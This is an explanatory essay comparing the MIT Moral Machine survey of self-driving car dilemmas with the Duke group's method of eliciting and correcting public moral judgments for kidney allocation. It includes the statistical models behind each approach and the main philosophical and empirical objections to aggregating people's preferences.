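# Jana Schaich Borg's method for building moral judgment into AI, compared with the Moral Machine

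## The Moral Machine and the Duke kidney project

A self-driving car whose brakes fail may have to take one of two paths, each fatal to somebody, and a computer program that matches donated kidneys to patients affects who gets a transplant. Two research groups have looked to public opinion for the priorities such machines should follow. A team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. At Duke University in North Carolina, a group led by the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks people similar questions about kidneys, but wants to correct the answers for ignorance, confusion and bias before a machine uses them.

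In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Conitzer gave two reasons why people cannot make these decisions as they come up. A car in an emergency has no time to consult anybody. In a kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them trade donors with one another, there are too many possible trades for a person to compare, so a computer does the searching and somebody has to define a good result. A committee can work from a loose guideline, such as favouring patients with more years ahead of them, but code will rank patients in some definite way, whether or not the programmers gave the ranking any thought. Conitzer remarks that ethics courses do not usually end in a formula that programmers could type in.

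Both groups therefore use moral preference elicitation, which means asking people to decide moral cases to learn what they value. Their basic tool is the pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two options. In one Moral Machine case, a car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. In a kidney case, people might choose which of two patients receives a single kidney. The first patient is thirty and new to the waiting list, while the second is fifty, has been on the list for four years and supports two children.

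A single answer reveals little because the options differ in several ways at once. Many answers, with the facts varied each time, show which facts influence people's choices and by how much. The morally relevant features of a case are the facts that people think *should* affect the decision. Age is a common candidate, and having dependent children is a disputed one. People can also be influenced by facts they think should not matter, so their choices alone don't show which features they consider morally relevant.

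### The Moral Machine experiment

The site opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, reported that the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors to the main part of the site saw thirteen accidents in a row, each with two pictured outcomes, and clicked on the one they thought the car should choose. Either outcome killed one group of characters and spared another, usually with one to five on each side. The twenty possible characters included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors could click a button to read a description of each outcome. They could not call the two outcomes equal or decline to choose, which makes this a forced choice. A summary at the end showed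 whom they had spared and killed most often and how their priorities compared with everybody else's, and they could share it on social media. Awad and colleagues call the site a "serious game", and this format largely explains the numbers.

The Moral Machine's dilemmas varied in nine factors. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Every session included two dilemmas on each of these six, plus one generated completely at random. The other three factors varied in the background of all the dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The factors combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas. Hardly anyone can have seen the same one twice, so the data contain almost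 no evidence on whether a person would give the same answer again.

The researchers chose the factors, and they say in the paper's supplement that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others. Afterwards, visitors could use sliders to show how much each factor mattered to them. This offered one way to compare what swayed people with what they thought should sway them, but the paper does not analyse the slider answers.

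To pull the factors apart, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a technique that estimates the separate effects of several attributes from people's choices between randomly assembled options. For age, one takes the dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one and computes:

effect of age = P(younger group spared) − P(older group spared)

The researchers randomized the rest of each case, such as who sat in the car and who crossed on red, so those differences average out. Some combinations came up more often by design, and the researchers reweighted the data to correct for this. The effect of age was 0.49. Since each choice spared exactly one of the two groups, visitors spared the younger group in roughly 75 cases out of 100 and the older group in 25. The effect of staying on course rather than swerving was only 0.06, or about 53 cases to 47.

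The three strongest preferences were for sparing younger people over older ones, humans over pets, and more lives over fewer. Visitors also favoured people who crossed legally, people of higher status and fit people, and had weaker preferences for women and pedestrians. Awad and colleagues also ranked individual characters by how much the probability of survival changed when each one replaced a lone adult. The probability was 0.15 higher for a girl and 0.16 lower for a cat. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat.

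The participants were people who had heard of the site, not a random sample, so these figures may not represent anyone else. Of the 492,921 people who answered an optional survey, about 70 percent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and little changed except the preference for pedestrians. They concede that this reweighting assumes, for instance, that women who took the test resemble women who did not. Within the survey group, none of the nine preferences changed direction with age, sex, income, education, politics or religion. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

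Countries differed more. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects, then had a clustering algorithm merge the countries with the most similar profiles step by step. Three large clusters came out:

| Cluster | Countries | How its preferences stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for leaving the car on course |
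| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for higher status, for women and for the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Respondents from places with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and respondents from more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more differently. The researchers take these correlations as evidence that the answers are informative even though the sample was self-selected. That seems fair, but a correlation across countries doesn't show how much thought any one visitor put in.

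Awad and colleagues present their results as the start of a public conversation and as information for carmakers and governments. They write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules appal them. Their main example is a German ethics commission, which in 2017 ruled out any distinction by age. They do not ask Germany to change this rule, but they warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain itself when a car kills some. Elsewhere they go further and look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled them, which is hard to read as only a description.

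"The Moral Machine experiment" acknowledges several limits. The sample is not representative, so policymakers should not treat the data as definitive. The dilemmas assumed complete certainty about who the characters were and who would die, which no real car will have. None of the characters was the visitor's own child or spouse. People also answered before self-driving cars were common, so their views may shift once there are real victims.

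### From answers to a decision rule

Researchers had moved from recording preferences to acting on them even before the *Nature* paper. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the site's data to build a program that chooses between accidents. Three of them, Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, also worked on the experiment. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that Awad has called the experiment's original purpose purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues agree that the site began as a way to understand people, and say their own work started when they realised that the same data could automate decisions. They also credit a 2017 position paper by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and two co-authors with suggesting that models of people's values might vote, so the Duke group contributed to the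 idea.

The data came from 1,303,778 visitors, now treated as voters, and 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons. The first task is to fit a model to each voter. Every outcome becomes a list of 23 numbers, which record whether the people in question are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the twenty characters, and the total. A voter's model is a matching list of 23 weights, written β. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives an outcome *x* a score, β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to the scores, and the probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* becomes:

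P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 84 percent. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable.

The next step is aggregation, which combines many people's judgments into one ranking, model or policy. Noothigattu and colleagues average the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. They do this in advance because a car in an emergency has a fraction of a second and cannot poll a million models. The average can contradict the majority. Suppose that two voters' models put outcome A ahead of outcome B by 0.2 points each, while a third voter's model puts B ahead by a full point. Two of the three voters favour A, but the average favours B by 0.2, so the car would choose B. A voter whose answers fit a sharp pattern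 gets large weights, and so affects the average more than one whose answers look undecided.

In a new case, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no vote is needed at that point. If a voting rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, and extra support never hurts an option, then applying it to the preferences that the averaged model implies will always place the highest-scoring outcome among the winners. They intend the procedure only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

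They tested it on 3,000 invented cases. The averaged model agreed with a much slower vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent when there were ten, so averaging loses little. They could not directly check how faithfully the individual models represent the people behind them, since nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would jointly choose in a case they never saw. In simulations with artificial voters, the fitted models found the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent with 100; the real visitors supplied about 14 each. Later work that shared information across the models predicted people's choices better. Noothigattu and colleagues also grant that visitors may have been poorly informed or in a hurry, but believe that much of this noise cancels out when the models are combined.

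### Why the Duke group started with kidneys

Schaich Borg expects the Duke group's techniques to carry over to cars, and Sinnott-Armstrong describes the MIT team as having done for cars what the Duke group did for kidneys. The Duke group began with kidneys for practical reasons. Schaich Borg told Sergay that driving is "so unconstrained", with all kinds of people and situations and everything happening fast, whereas a kidney exchange involves a certain set of people in a fairly constrained context, where one can picture how an AI system would fit in. Sinnott-Armstrong calls the kidney problem relatively simple and notes that a hospital ethics committee has time to think over a computer's suggestion. A car would also have to work out from a camera image whether the figure on the pavement is a child or a pensioner. Schaich Borg says that humans tire and judge worse at the end of a long day,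 so the group wants to "just build some help" for the people who make the decisions, and surgeons would still have the final say. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a committee with ten cases and one hour. The members write down their verdicts beforehand, find that the computer disagrees with them on two, and spend the hour on those.

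## Objections to aggregating uninformed moral judgments

Turning clicks on a website into a rule for a car takes an argument with three premises:

1. People's quick answers to moral dilemmas show what they value.
2. Combining those answers shows what society values.
3. Machines should follow what society values.

If all three premises are true, machines should follow the combined answers. Noothigattu and colleagues come closest to acting on this argument. Awad and colleagues mostly want governments to know what the public prefers, which is a weaker position than the third premise. Critics have objected to every premise, and a reply that defends one usually doesn't defend the others.

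### Do quick answers show what people value?

Someone clicking through thirteen accidents for fun may misread a picture or overlook a fact. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that people may also answer from personal desires and prejudices instead of from values such as equality and justice. Noothigattu and colleagues expect such noise to cancel out. This works for mistakes in different directions, but not for a prejudice that most visitors share, because more answers only give a more precise measurement of that prejudice.

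The format of the question can distort the answers too. In a forced choice, a person who thinks sex should not matter still has to pick the men or the women, and a slight leaning is enough to decide the answer. If most people lean the same way, the total looks like a strong public preference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, a comment on the Moral Machine in *Nature*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) tested what happens when people do not have to choose.

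Bigman and Gray's main study had 2,352 participants from Britain and the United States, recruited to roughly match each population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each question concerned one feature. About half the participants, assigned at random, had to choose, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The rest could also answer that cars should treat the two groups' lives equally. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded this third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The table shows the results for three features, including figures from the supplement as reported in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024).

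| Feature | Forced choice | Chose equal treatment when allowed | Chose equal treatment after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Gender | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Number of lives | 99.6% save more people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

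In a reply in the same issue, Awad and colleagues (2020) object that the original third option leaves out the word "kill" and so sounds more attractive than the other two. An equally accurate wording would be to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. On half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new wording, but the second study also drew on a different pool of people, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

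They also argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided each case on something else, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect. The argument has some merit. In the Moral Machine, where other facts varied as well, visitors spared the women in only about 56 percent of cases, compared with 87.7 percent in Bigman and Gray's bare forced choice. But this is a lot to expect of somebody playing a game, and Awad and colleagues concede that visitors had no way to state a preference for equality in the dilemmas themselves.

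Their best evidence comes from the sliders that the 2018 paper did not analyse. A visitor could set the age slider, for instance, anywhere between a baby and an elderly person, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally stayed strong. The most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the four preferences that had been weak in the dilemmas.

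Social status was the exception. In the dilemmas, its effect was 0.35, the same as the effect of crossing legally, which means that visitors spared the higher-status group in roughly two cases out of three. On the sliders, they kept their preference for the law-abiding but not the one for status. Awad and colleagues accept that the choices may show an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. Nobody could have told from the choices alone which of the two preferences people endorsed, yet the voting program learned from those choices. The Outline's *What would the average human do?* reports that if the program had to hit either a homeless person or somebody with a home, it would kill the homeless person. The reporter had put the question to one of the program's creators, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia.

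Whether people want cars to consider age remains unsettled. Most people in Bigman and Gray's reworded study wanted cars to ignore it, while most slider users did not. Paulo and colleagues suspect that slider users were reluctant to contradict themselves, since each slider started at a position estimated from that visitor's own choices. They also find "equality" ambiguous. It could mean that the car ignores who people are and stays on course, or that it picks a victim at random. If it means a random pick even when the groups differ in size, the car would kill the larger group about half the time, which almost nobody wants. Awad and colleagues themselves suggest that people's preferences here may be fragmented and not yet solidified. If so, there may be no settled value for any question format to reveal.

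People's answers also depend on whose conduct they are judging. The Moral Machine asked what a car should do, but a rule for cars is something that engineers write in advance. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting it would save the four and kill another miner on a side track. Each participant judged one of four agents, and the share who thought the agent should divert the train, or program the robot to divert it, was:

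- 73.1 percent for a repairman
- 78.7 percent for a repair robot
- 68.3 percent for the same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers
- 65.3 percent for the engineers who program it

The difference between the robot and the engineers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the one between the repairman and the engineers is less certain (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to letting a machine make such decisions at all. A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a simple vote would have given the same result each time. The differences matter more for a method that also uses the strength of people's support. Another 89 participants thought the train should be diverted even though doing so was morally impermissible, a view they could not have expressed by clicking on one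 of two pictures.

### Does combining the answers show what society values?

Critics often object that the Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers. Bigman and Gray's results weaken this objection somewhat, because their forced-choice participants came from roughly representative samples and favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine's visitors. For Britain and the United States, at least, the question format may matter more than who answered. It is harder to say which society the combined answers describe, because Noothigattu and colleagues averaged voters from all over the world and preferences differ between countries. A government that wants to know its own citizens' views would need its own survey.

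Even with a perfect sample, somebody has to choose a method of aggregation, and the choice affects who gets their way. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the averaging of weights in a population with a majority and a minority. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights. One can picture each group's list of weights as an arrow. Only its direction affects how the group ranks the options, and the wider the angle between two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all cases, if the cases are spread evenly in every direction. The averaged arrow lies between the two, and:

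share of disputed cases the minority wins = (angle from majority to average) ÷ (angle from majority to minority)

If a minority makes up a quarter of the population and its arrow is 90 degrees from the majority's, the average lies about 18 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins about 20 percent of the disputes. At 150 degrees, the average is only 13 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins about 9 percent. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls short of a proportional 25 percent.

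That happens when everybody answers honestly, but people who know how the system works can exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly match its own true preferences. Sometimes the two sides never settle, because one of them can always gain by changing its report. Whenever they reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since no car's behavior depended on their answers, but that would change if manufacturers used the results.

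Other ways of combining the same answers give different results. Taking the median of each weight separately would make the minority lose every dispute, even if everyone answered honestly. Picking one person at random and adopting that person's weights for everybody would give the minority a chance of prevailing in proportion to its size and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would leave a major decision to chance.

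Whether averaging is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. If each case were decided by majority vote, Feffer and colleagues' minority would lose every time, so averaging honest answers treats it better than the usual democratic procedure does. A defender of majority rule could accept their theorems and still consider averaging fair, but would be relying on a view about fairness that did not come from the survey.

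Engineers often turn to public opinion because philosophers cannot agree on a moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that aggregation in general only relocates the moral decisions, since somebody must still settle whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. No neutral rule is available. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three reasonable conditions at once: an option that everybody prefers should win, the ranking of two options should not depend on a third, and no single person should dictate the result. Some matters may also be better left to individuals. A phone that filters images for its owner, for example, arguably should follow the owner's views on nudity and not the average user's. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that leaving some matters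 to individuals can conflict with other plausible conditions.

The Moral Machine illustrates the argument. Its creators asked about age, gender and status but not race, so they decided which preferences could affect the result before anyone voted. Baum and Slavkovik want the people who design such systems to state and justify these choices and keep them open to challenge. They do not conclude that engineers should stop aggregating. Their demand is sensible, but it means giving up the hope that a survey alone can settle the moral questions.

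### Should machines follow what society values?

Even if a survey captured what society values, popularity would not make a policy right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* treats the step from preferences to duties as a case of the naturalistic fallacy, here meaning the mistake of deriving what ought to happen from facts alone. A designer who summarizes what people prefer commits this fallacy only by taking the summary as proof that the machine is moral.

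In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) makes a much angrier case. He breaks the project into four steps and thinks every one fails. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. They then claim that buyers and manufacturers can trust cars programmed accordingly. Next, they treat the agreement as a moral licence. Finally, they treat that licence as permission to program cars that kill people outside to protect those inside.

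Harris argues partly from legal cases. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they had done it to survive. In 2000 another English court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after long and careful proceedings. Harris infers that a democracy cannot use a survey to settle in advance whom a car may kill. He also argues that public morality develops slowly and often painfully, through history, art and experience, and that thoughtless answers given "as if playing a computer game" are no substitute. He compares asking the majority what is right to polling people on whether they would prefer the earth to be flat.

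Paulo and colleagues reject most of this. They argue that democracies change their laws, and that public preferences can legitimately inform the changes as long as they respect constitutional rights. The sailors also acted in a sudden emergency, whereas a regulator has time to write a general rule for accidents that will recur. In response to the polling analogy, they say that majorities can be wrong but so can moral philosophers. According to several studies, philosophers' intuitions are no less vulnerable than other people's to the order and wording of questions. This evidence undermines the idea that philosophers should decide instead, but it doesn't answer Harris's complaint about ill-informed answers, because it doesn't show that knowing the facts makes no difference.

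They also make an exception, saying that majority opinion should carry less weight when it is directed against an identifiable minority, as when a mostly elderly population votes on whether to save the old or the young. Several of the Moral Machine's questions have this form, including those about age and status. Older respondents also favoured the young, so simple self-interest is unlikely to explain that result, but nobody has shown that homeless people agreed with their own low ranking.

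The Moral Machine team abandons the third premise when defending the project. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should turn the site's data directly into policy or code. Experts may understand the facts better than the public, but they still need some way to learn what the public wants, and both opinion polls and official comment periods miss many people. The team's example is the German ethics commission, which recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. It is hard to see how a manufacturer could do both, and public opinion might help decide which should take priority.

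Using the results only as advice answers Harris's main charge, since advice doesn't license anyone to kill. But the voting program was meant to make the decision itself. In The Outline, Procaccia defends it as a proof of concept, not ready for use, which shows that democracy can help with ethical decisions in AI. He grants that people sometimes decide badly but believes that "overall democracy works". The law professor James Grimmelmann objects in the same article that such a system is only as ethical as large numbers of people are.

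Procaccia's defence would be stronger if the Moral Machine had been more like an election. Voters know that they are voting, usually after months of public argument, and courts can strike down laws that violate a minority's rights. The site's visitors had none of that preparation, and the averaged weights include no such protection. Democracy may well justify giving the public a say in how cars behave, but it is a poor reason to treat these answers as the public's decision.

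The objections are good reasons not to let a machine act on raw survey answers, but they do not justify ignoring public opinion. The clearest case is social status, where people disowned the preference that their choices implied. Calling the results advice does not solve this problem, because a bad measurement can mislead a regulator too. Better-informed and more careful answers might solve it, but they would not settle whose answers count or how to combine them. The Duke group faces the same questions, because it also wants to combine many people's moral views.

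## How the Duke group elicits and corrects moral judgments

The Duke group corrects poor survey answers by predicting what the same person would say without ignorance, confusion or bias, by that person's own standards. The survey answer is the raw judgment, and the predicted answer is the corrected judgment. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) sets out the whole procedure and presents it as the team's, though Schaich Borg did not co-write the paper. The group's three leaders also wrote a book, *Moral AI* (2024), with a chapter called "Can AI Incorporate Human Morality?"

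Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon woken at three in the morning because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Most people, including the surgeon, would not defend a judgment made this way.

The idea of correcting such judgments comes from an argument about the death penalty. In 1972 the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that most Americans lacked the information needed to judge the morality of the death penalty, and would reject it if they knew more. Researchers can test this claim, known as the Marshall hypothesis, by informing people and asking them again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming it. They infer that statistical methods can show what the public would believe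 under better conditions, and that policy could follow those beliefs, though they expect this to be controversial. One study of the death penalty does not show that information would change many minds about kidney allocation, so each new topic needs its own experiments.

The philosophical model is the ideal observer, an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that this judge's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong, and that the judge could be mistaken. Some philosophers go further and hold that the disapproval is what makes the act wrong. A program that predicted people's corrected judgments would stand in for the ideal observer, and its builders would not first have to settle whether morality depends on consequences or on rules.

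### Finding the features that should count

The researchers first ask people which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. They build the model's categories from the facts people say should matter and leave out those people say should not. The Duke group thus lets the public choose the factors, whereas the MIT team chose the Moral Machine's nine factors itself.

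People's answers are often vague, and people who spend a few minutes on a survey will forget things. The researchers therefore merge and reword the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants whether they agree with the edited list. They repeat this until they have three lists: features that people consider relevant, features they consider irrelevant, and features they disagree about.

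In the group's early surveys, the vast majority of participants would ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, political views, wealth and dependence on government aid. Almost all wanted to count urgency, waiting time, the chance of a successful transplant, age, health and life expectancy. Most also wanted to count smoking, drinking and drug use, even if it occurred before the diagnosis. Participants disagreed about whether to count mental health, criminal records and dependents.

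These lists do not show why a feature matters. Someone who favours younger patients may care only about the years of life a transplant would add, and researchers would have to vary life expectancy separately from age to find out. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that no feasible set of experiments could answer every question of this kind.

### From choices to a personal model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight each deserves, so the researchers infer the weights from cases where features conflict. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give the example of a 34-year-old with two dependents and a history of three drinks a day, and a 46-year-old with one dependent and no history of drinking. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features,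 so the researchers can ask only about the most informative ones.

On the group's website, participants could also flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. This avoids the forced choice that Bigman and Gray criticised in the Moral Machine, and it helps show which differences matter to people. Someone who flips the coin when one patient would gain a year more than the other, but not when the gap is ten years, probably considers a single year too little to matter.

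A machine-learning program then fits a model to each participant. Sinnott-Armstrong told Sergay that a person might make 30 to 50 choices, and the program then predicts ten new ones and learns from its mistakes. In an early demonstration, its predictions were better than chance but not as good as the group had hoped.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the approach a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods. Programmers working top-down would have to choose a moral theory to apply. A program that learned bottom-up from people's own descriptions of moral problems would need enormous amounts of data and could not give a rejected patient a reason the patient would recognise. The hybrid learns from cases, but uses only features that people already accept as reasons.

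One suitable statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into weights. Each patient *i* gets a positive score *p*, and the probability that a person chooses *i* over *j* is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

To build the score from features, multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results to get a total *s*, and set p = eˢ. The formula then becomes:

P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

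The difference sᵢ − sⱼ is the log-odds of choosing *i* over *j*. If it is zero, the probability of choosing *i* is 50 percent, and if it is negative, *j* is more likely to be chosen. Noothigattu and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine's visitors works almost the same way but uses a slightly different curve to convert the difference into a probability.

For example, a hypothetical person's choices might imply weights of 0.8 for each decade of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent and −0.3 for each daily drink.

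| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | 2 | 1 |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 |
| Daily drinks | 4 | 0 |
| Total with all three weights | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total without the drinking weight | 1.6 | 1.3 |

With all three weights, the log-odds for A are 0.4 − 1.3 = −0.9, which gives a 29 percent chance that this person chooses A.

### Correcting the model

Suppose the same person says that drinking should not affect who gets a kidney. When people consistently say a feature should not matter but still use it in their choices, Skorburg and colleagues propose updating the model to ignore that feature. Without the drinking weight, the log-odds for A become 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3, and the chance of choosing A rises to 57 percent.

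The effect on a vote can be larger. A second person might have the same weights and the same opinion about drinking as the first, and a third might differ only in having ignored drinking all along. If each person's vote goes to the patient their model gives the better chance, B wins two to one under the raw models. Under the corrected models, A wins unanimously, although nobody has changed their mind about what should count.

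Deleting a weight is a simplification. This person may have ranked drinkers lower because they seemed likely to damage the new kidney, and might stand by that reason. Features can also interact, which a plain sum of weights cannot capture. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that having many children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) to find out how much such simple models leave out.

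Removing a feature does not always remove the bias. A model without data on race may still use postcodes, which correlate with race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore compare the chances of Black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correct the model for any gap. This requires data on race, even though race must not count for or against a patient.

To account for ignorance, the researchers would test how much participants know, or give different groups no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot, and measure how their choices differ. If people's answers change and they agree that the new facts are relevant, the informed answer is probably closer to their values.

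To detect confusion, the researchers would vary the complexity of the cases. They might describe patients by three, six or nine features, or show many patients at once. If a feature carries great weight for somebody only in the complicated cases, that person may be confused. But the extra facts may also have given the person a good reason to judge differently, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these explanations are hard to tell apart. The researchers would also correct for the effects of question order and wording by predicting what people would say after seeing both versions.

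The Duke researchers describe these proposals as rough and say they have not tested all of them. Some corrections rest on firmer evidence than others. When a person says that drinking should not count as a reason, the researchers can base the correction on that person's own statement. An experiment that informs only some participants shows how people react to the information on average, so using it to correct one person's answer assumes that this person would react the same way.

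### From personal models to a public rule

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method artificial improved democracy, or AID. It is democratic because it starts from surveys of the public, improved because it corrects common errors, and artificial because a computer program carries it out. They also want to use it to allocate hospital beds, experimental treatments and other scarce medical resources.

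The group leaves open how to combine the personal models. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, its 2017 position paper by Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, lists several options: use the values of one person or group, hold a vote among the models, or keep only the values that everybody shares. The paper also suggests that one person's moral mistakes may have little effect on the combined result. Mistakes that most people share will still affect it, so correction is most useful for those.

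The group has also built and simulated a rule for kidney exchanges, which resembles the Moral Machine work more than it resembles AID. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first 100 participants each named four attributes they thought should count and four they thought should not. Eighty mentioned age as one that should count, probably in part because the instructions used it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as diet or drug use, had 53 mentions and general health had 44. Dependents had only 18, so the researchers kept the first three.

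Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Each participant judged all 28 pairs and had to pick one patient from each. Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of Bradley-Terry scores to the 8,092 answers. The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the young, healthy, heavy drinker scored 0.10. The old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission came last with 0.003. These scores predict choices, and the researchers warn that a score four times as high does not make a patient's life four times as important.

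Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between equally large sets. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 percent of patient-donor pairs found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the highest-scoring type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. In a system like this, a correction would matter mainly if it changed the order of the patients.

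Freedman and colleagues filtered the features but did not correct the answers. They recommend that whoever sets the priorities be able to consult experts, for example about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They do not want a real exchange to adopt their weights. Conitzer suggested to Sergay that a jury of randomly chosen citizens could hear expert witnesses, since medical training doesn't particularly qualify anyone to decide whether it should matter that a patient has children.

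The Duke group and the Moral Machine both gathered forced choices online and pooled them into one set of weights. Schaich Borg told Sergay that the Duke group also planned a website for people anywhere in the world. Freedman and colleagues describe the voting program for cars as a version of their own approach. Sinnott-Armstrong also likened the two projects when speaking to Sergay, and added that the MIT team had found that many people consider age morally relevant. The Moral Machine's dilemmas could show only that age influenced people's choices, not that people considered it morally relevant, and the Duke procedure depends on that distinction. In this case, however, the slider answers support Sinnott-Armstrong's reading.

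A single set of scores also hides disagreement. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) used the Duke data to estimate how widely people's weights vary. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, Freedman's program draws a set of weights at random from that spread and uses it to rate the patients who could receive the new donor's kidney, so unusual views sometimes have an influence. Freedman ranked each recipient's type by the drawn weights, from 1 for the most preferred to 8 for the least. The average rank was typically 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. This comparison favours the new program, because only that program used the drawn weights to choose its matches. It is also debatable whether a random draw should affect who gets a kidney.

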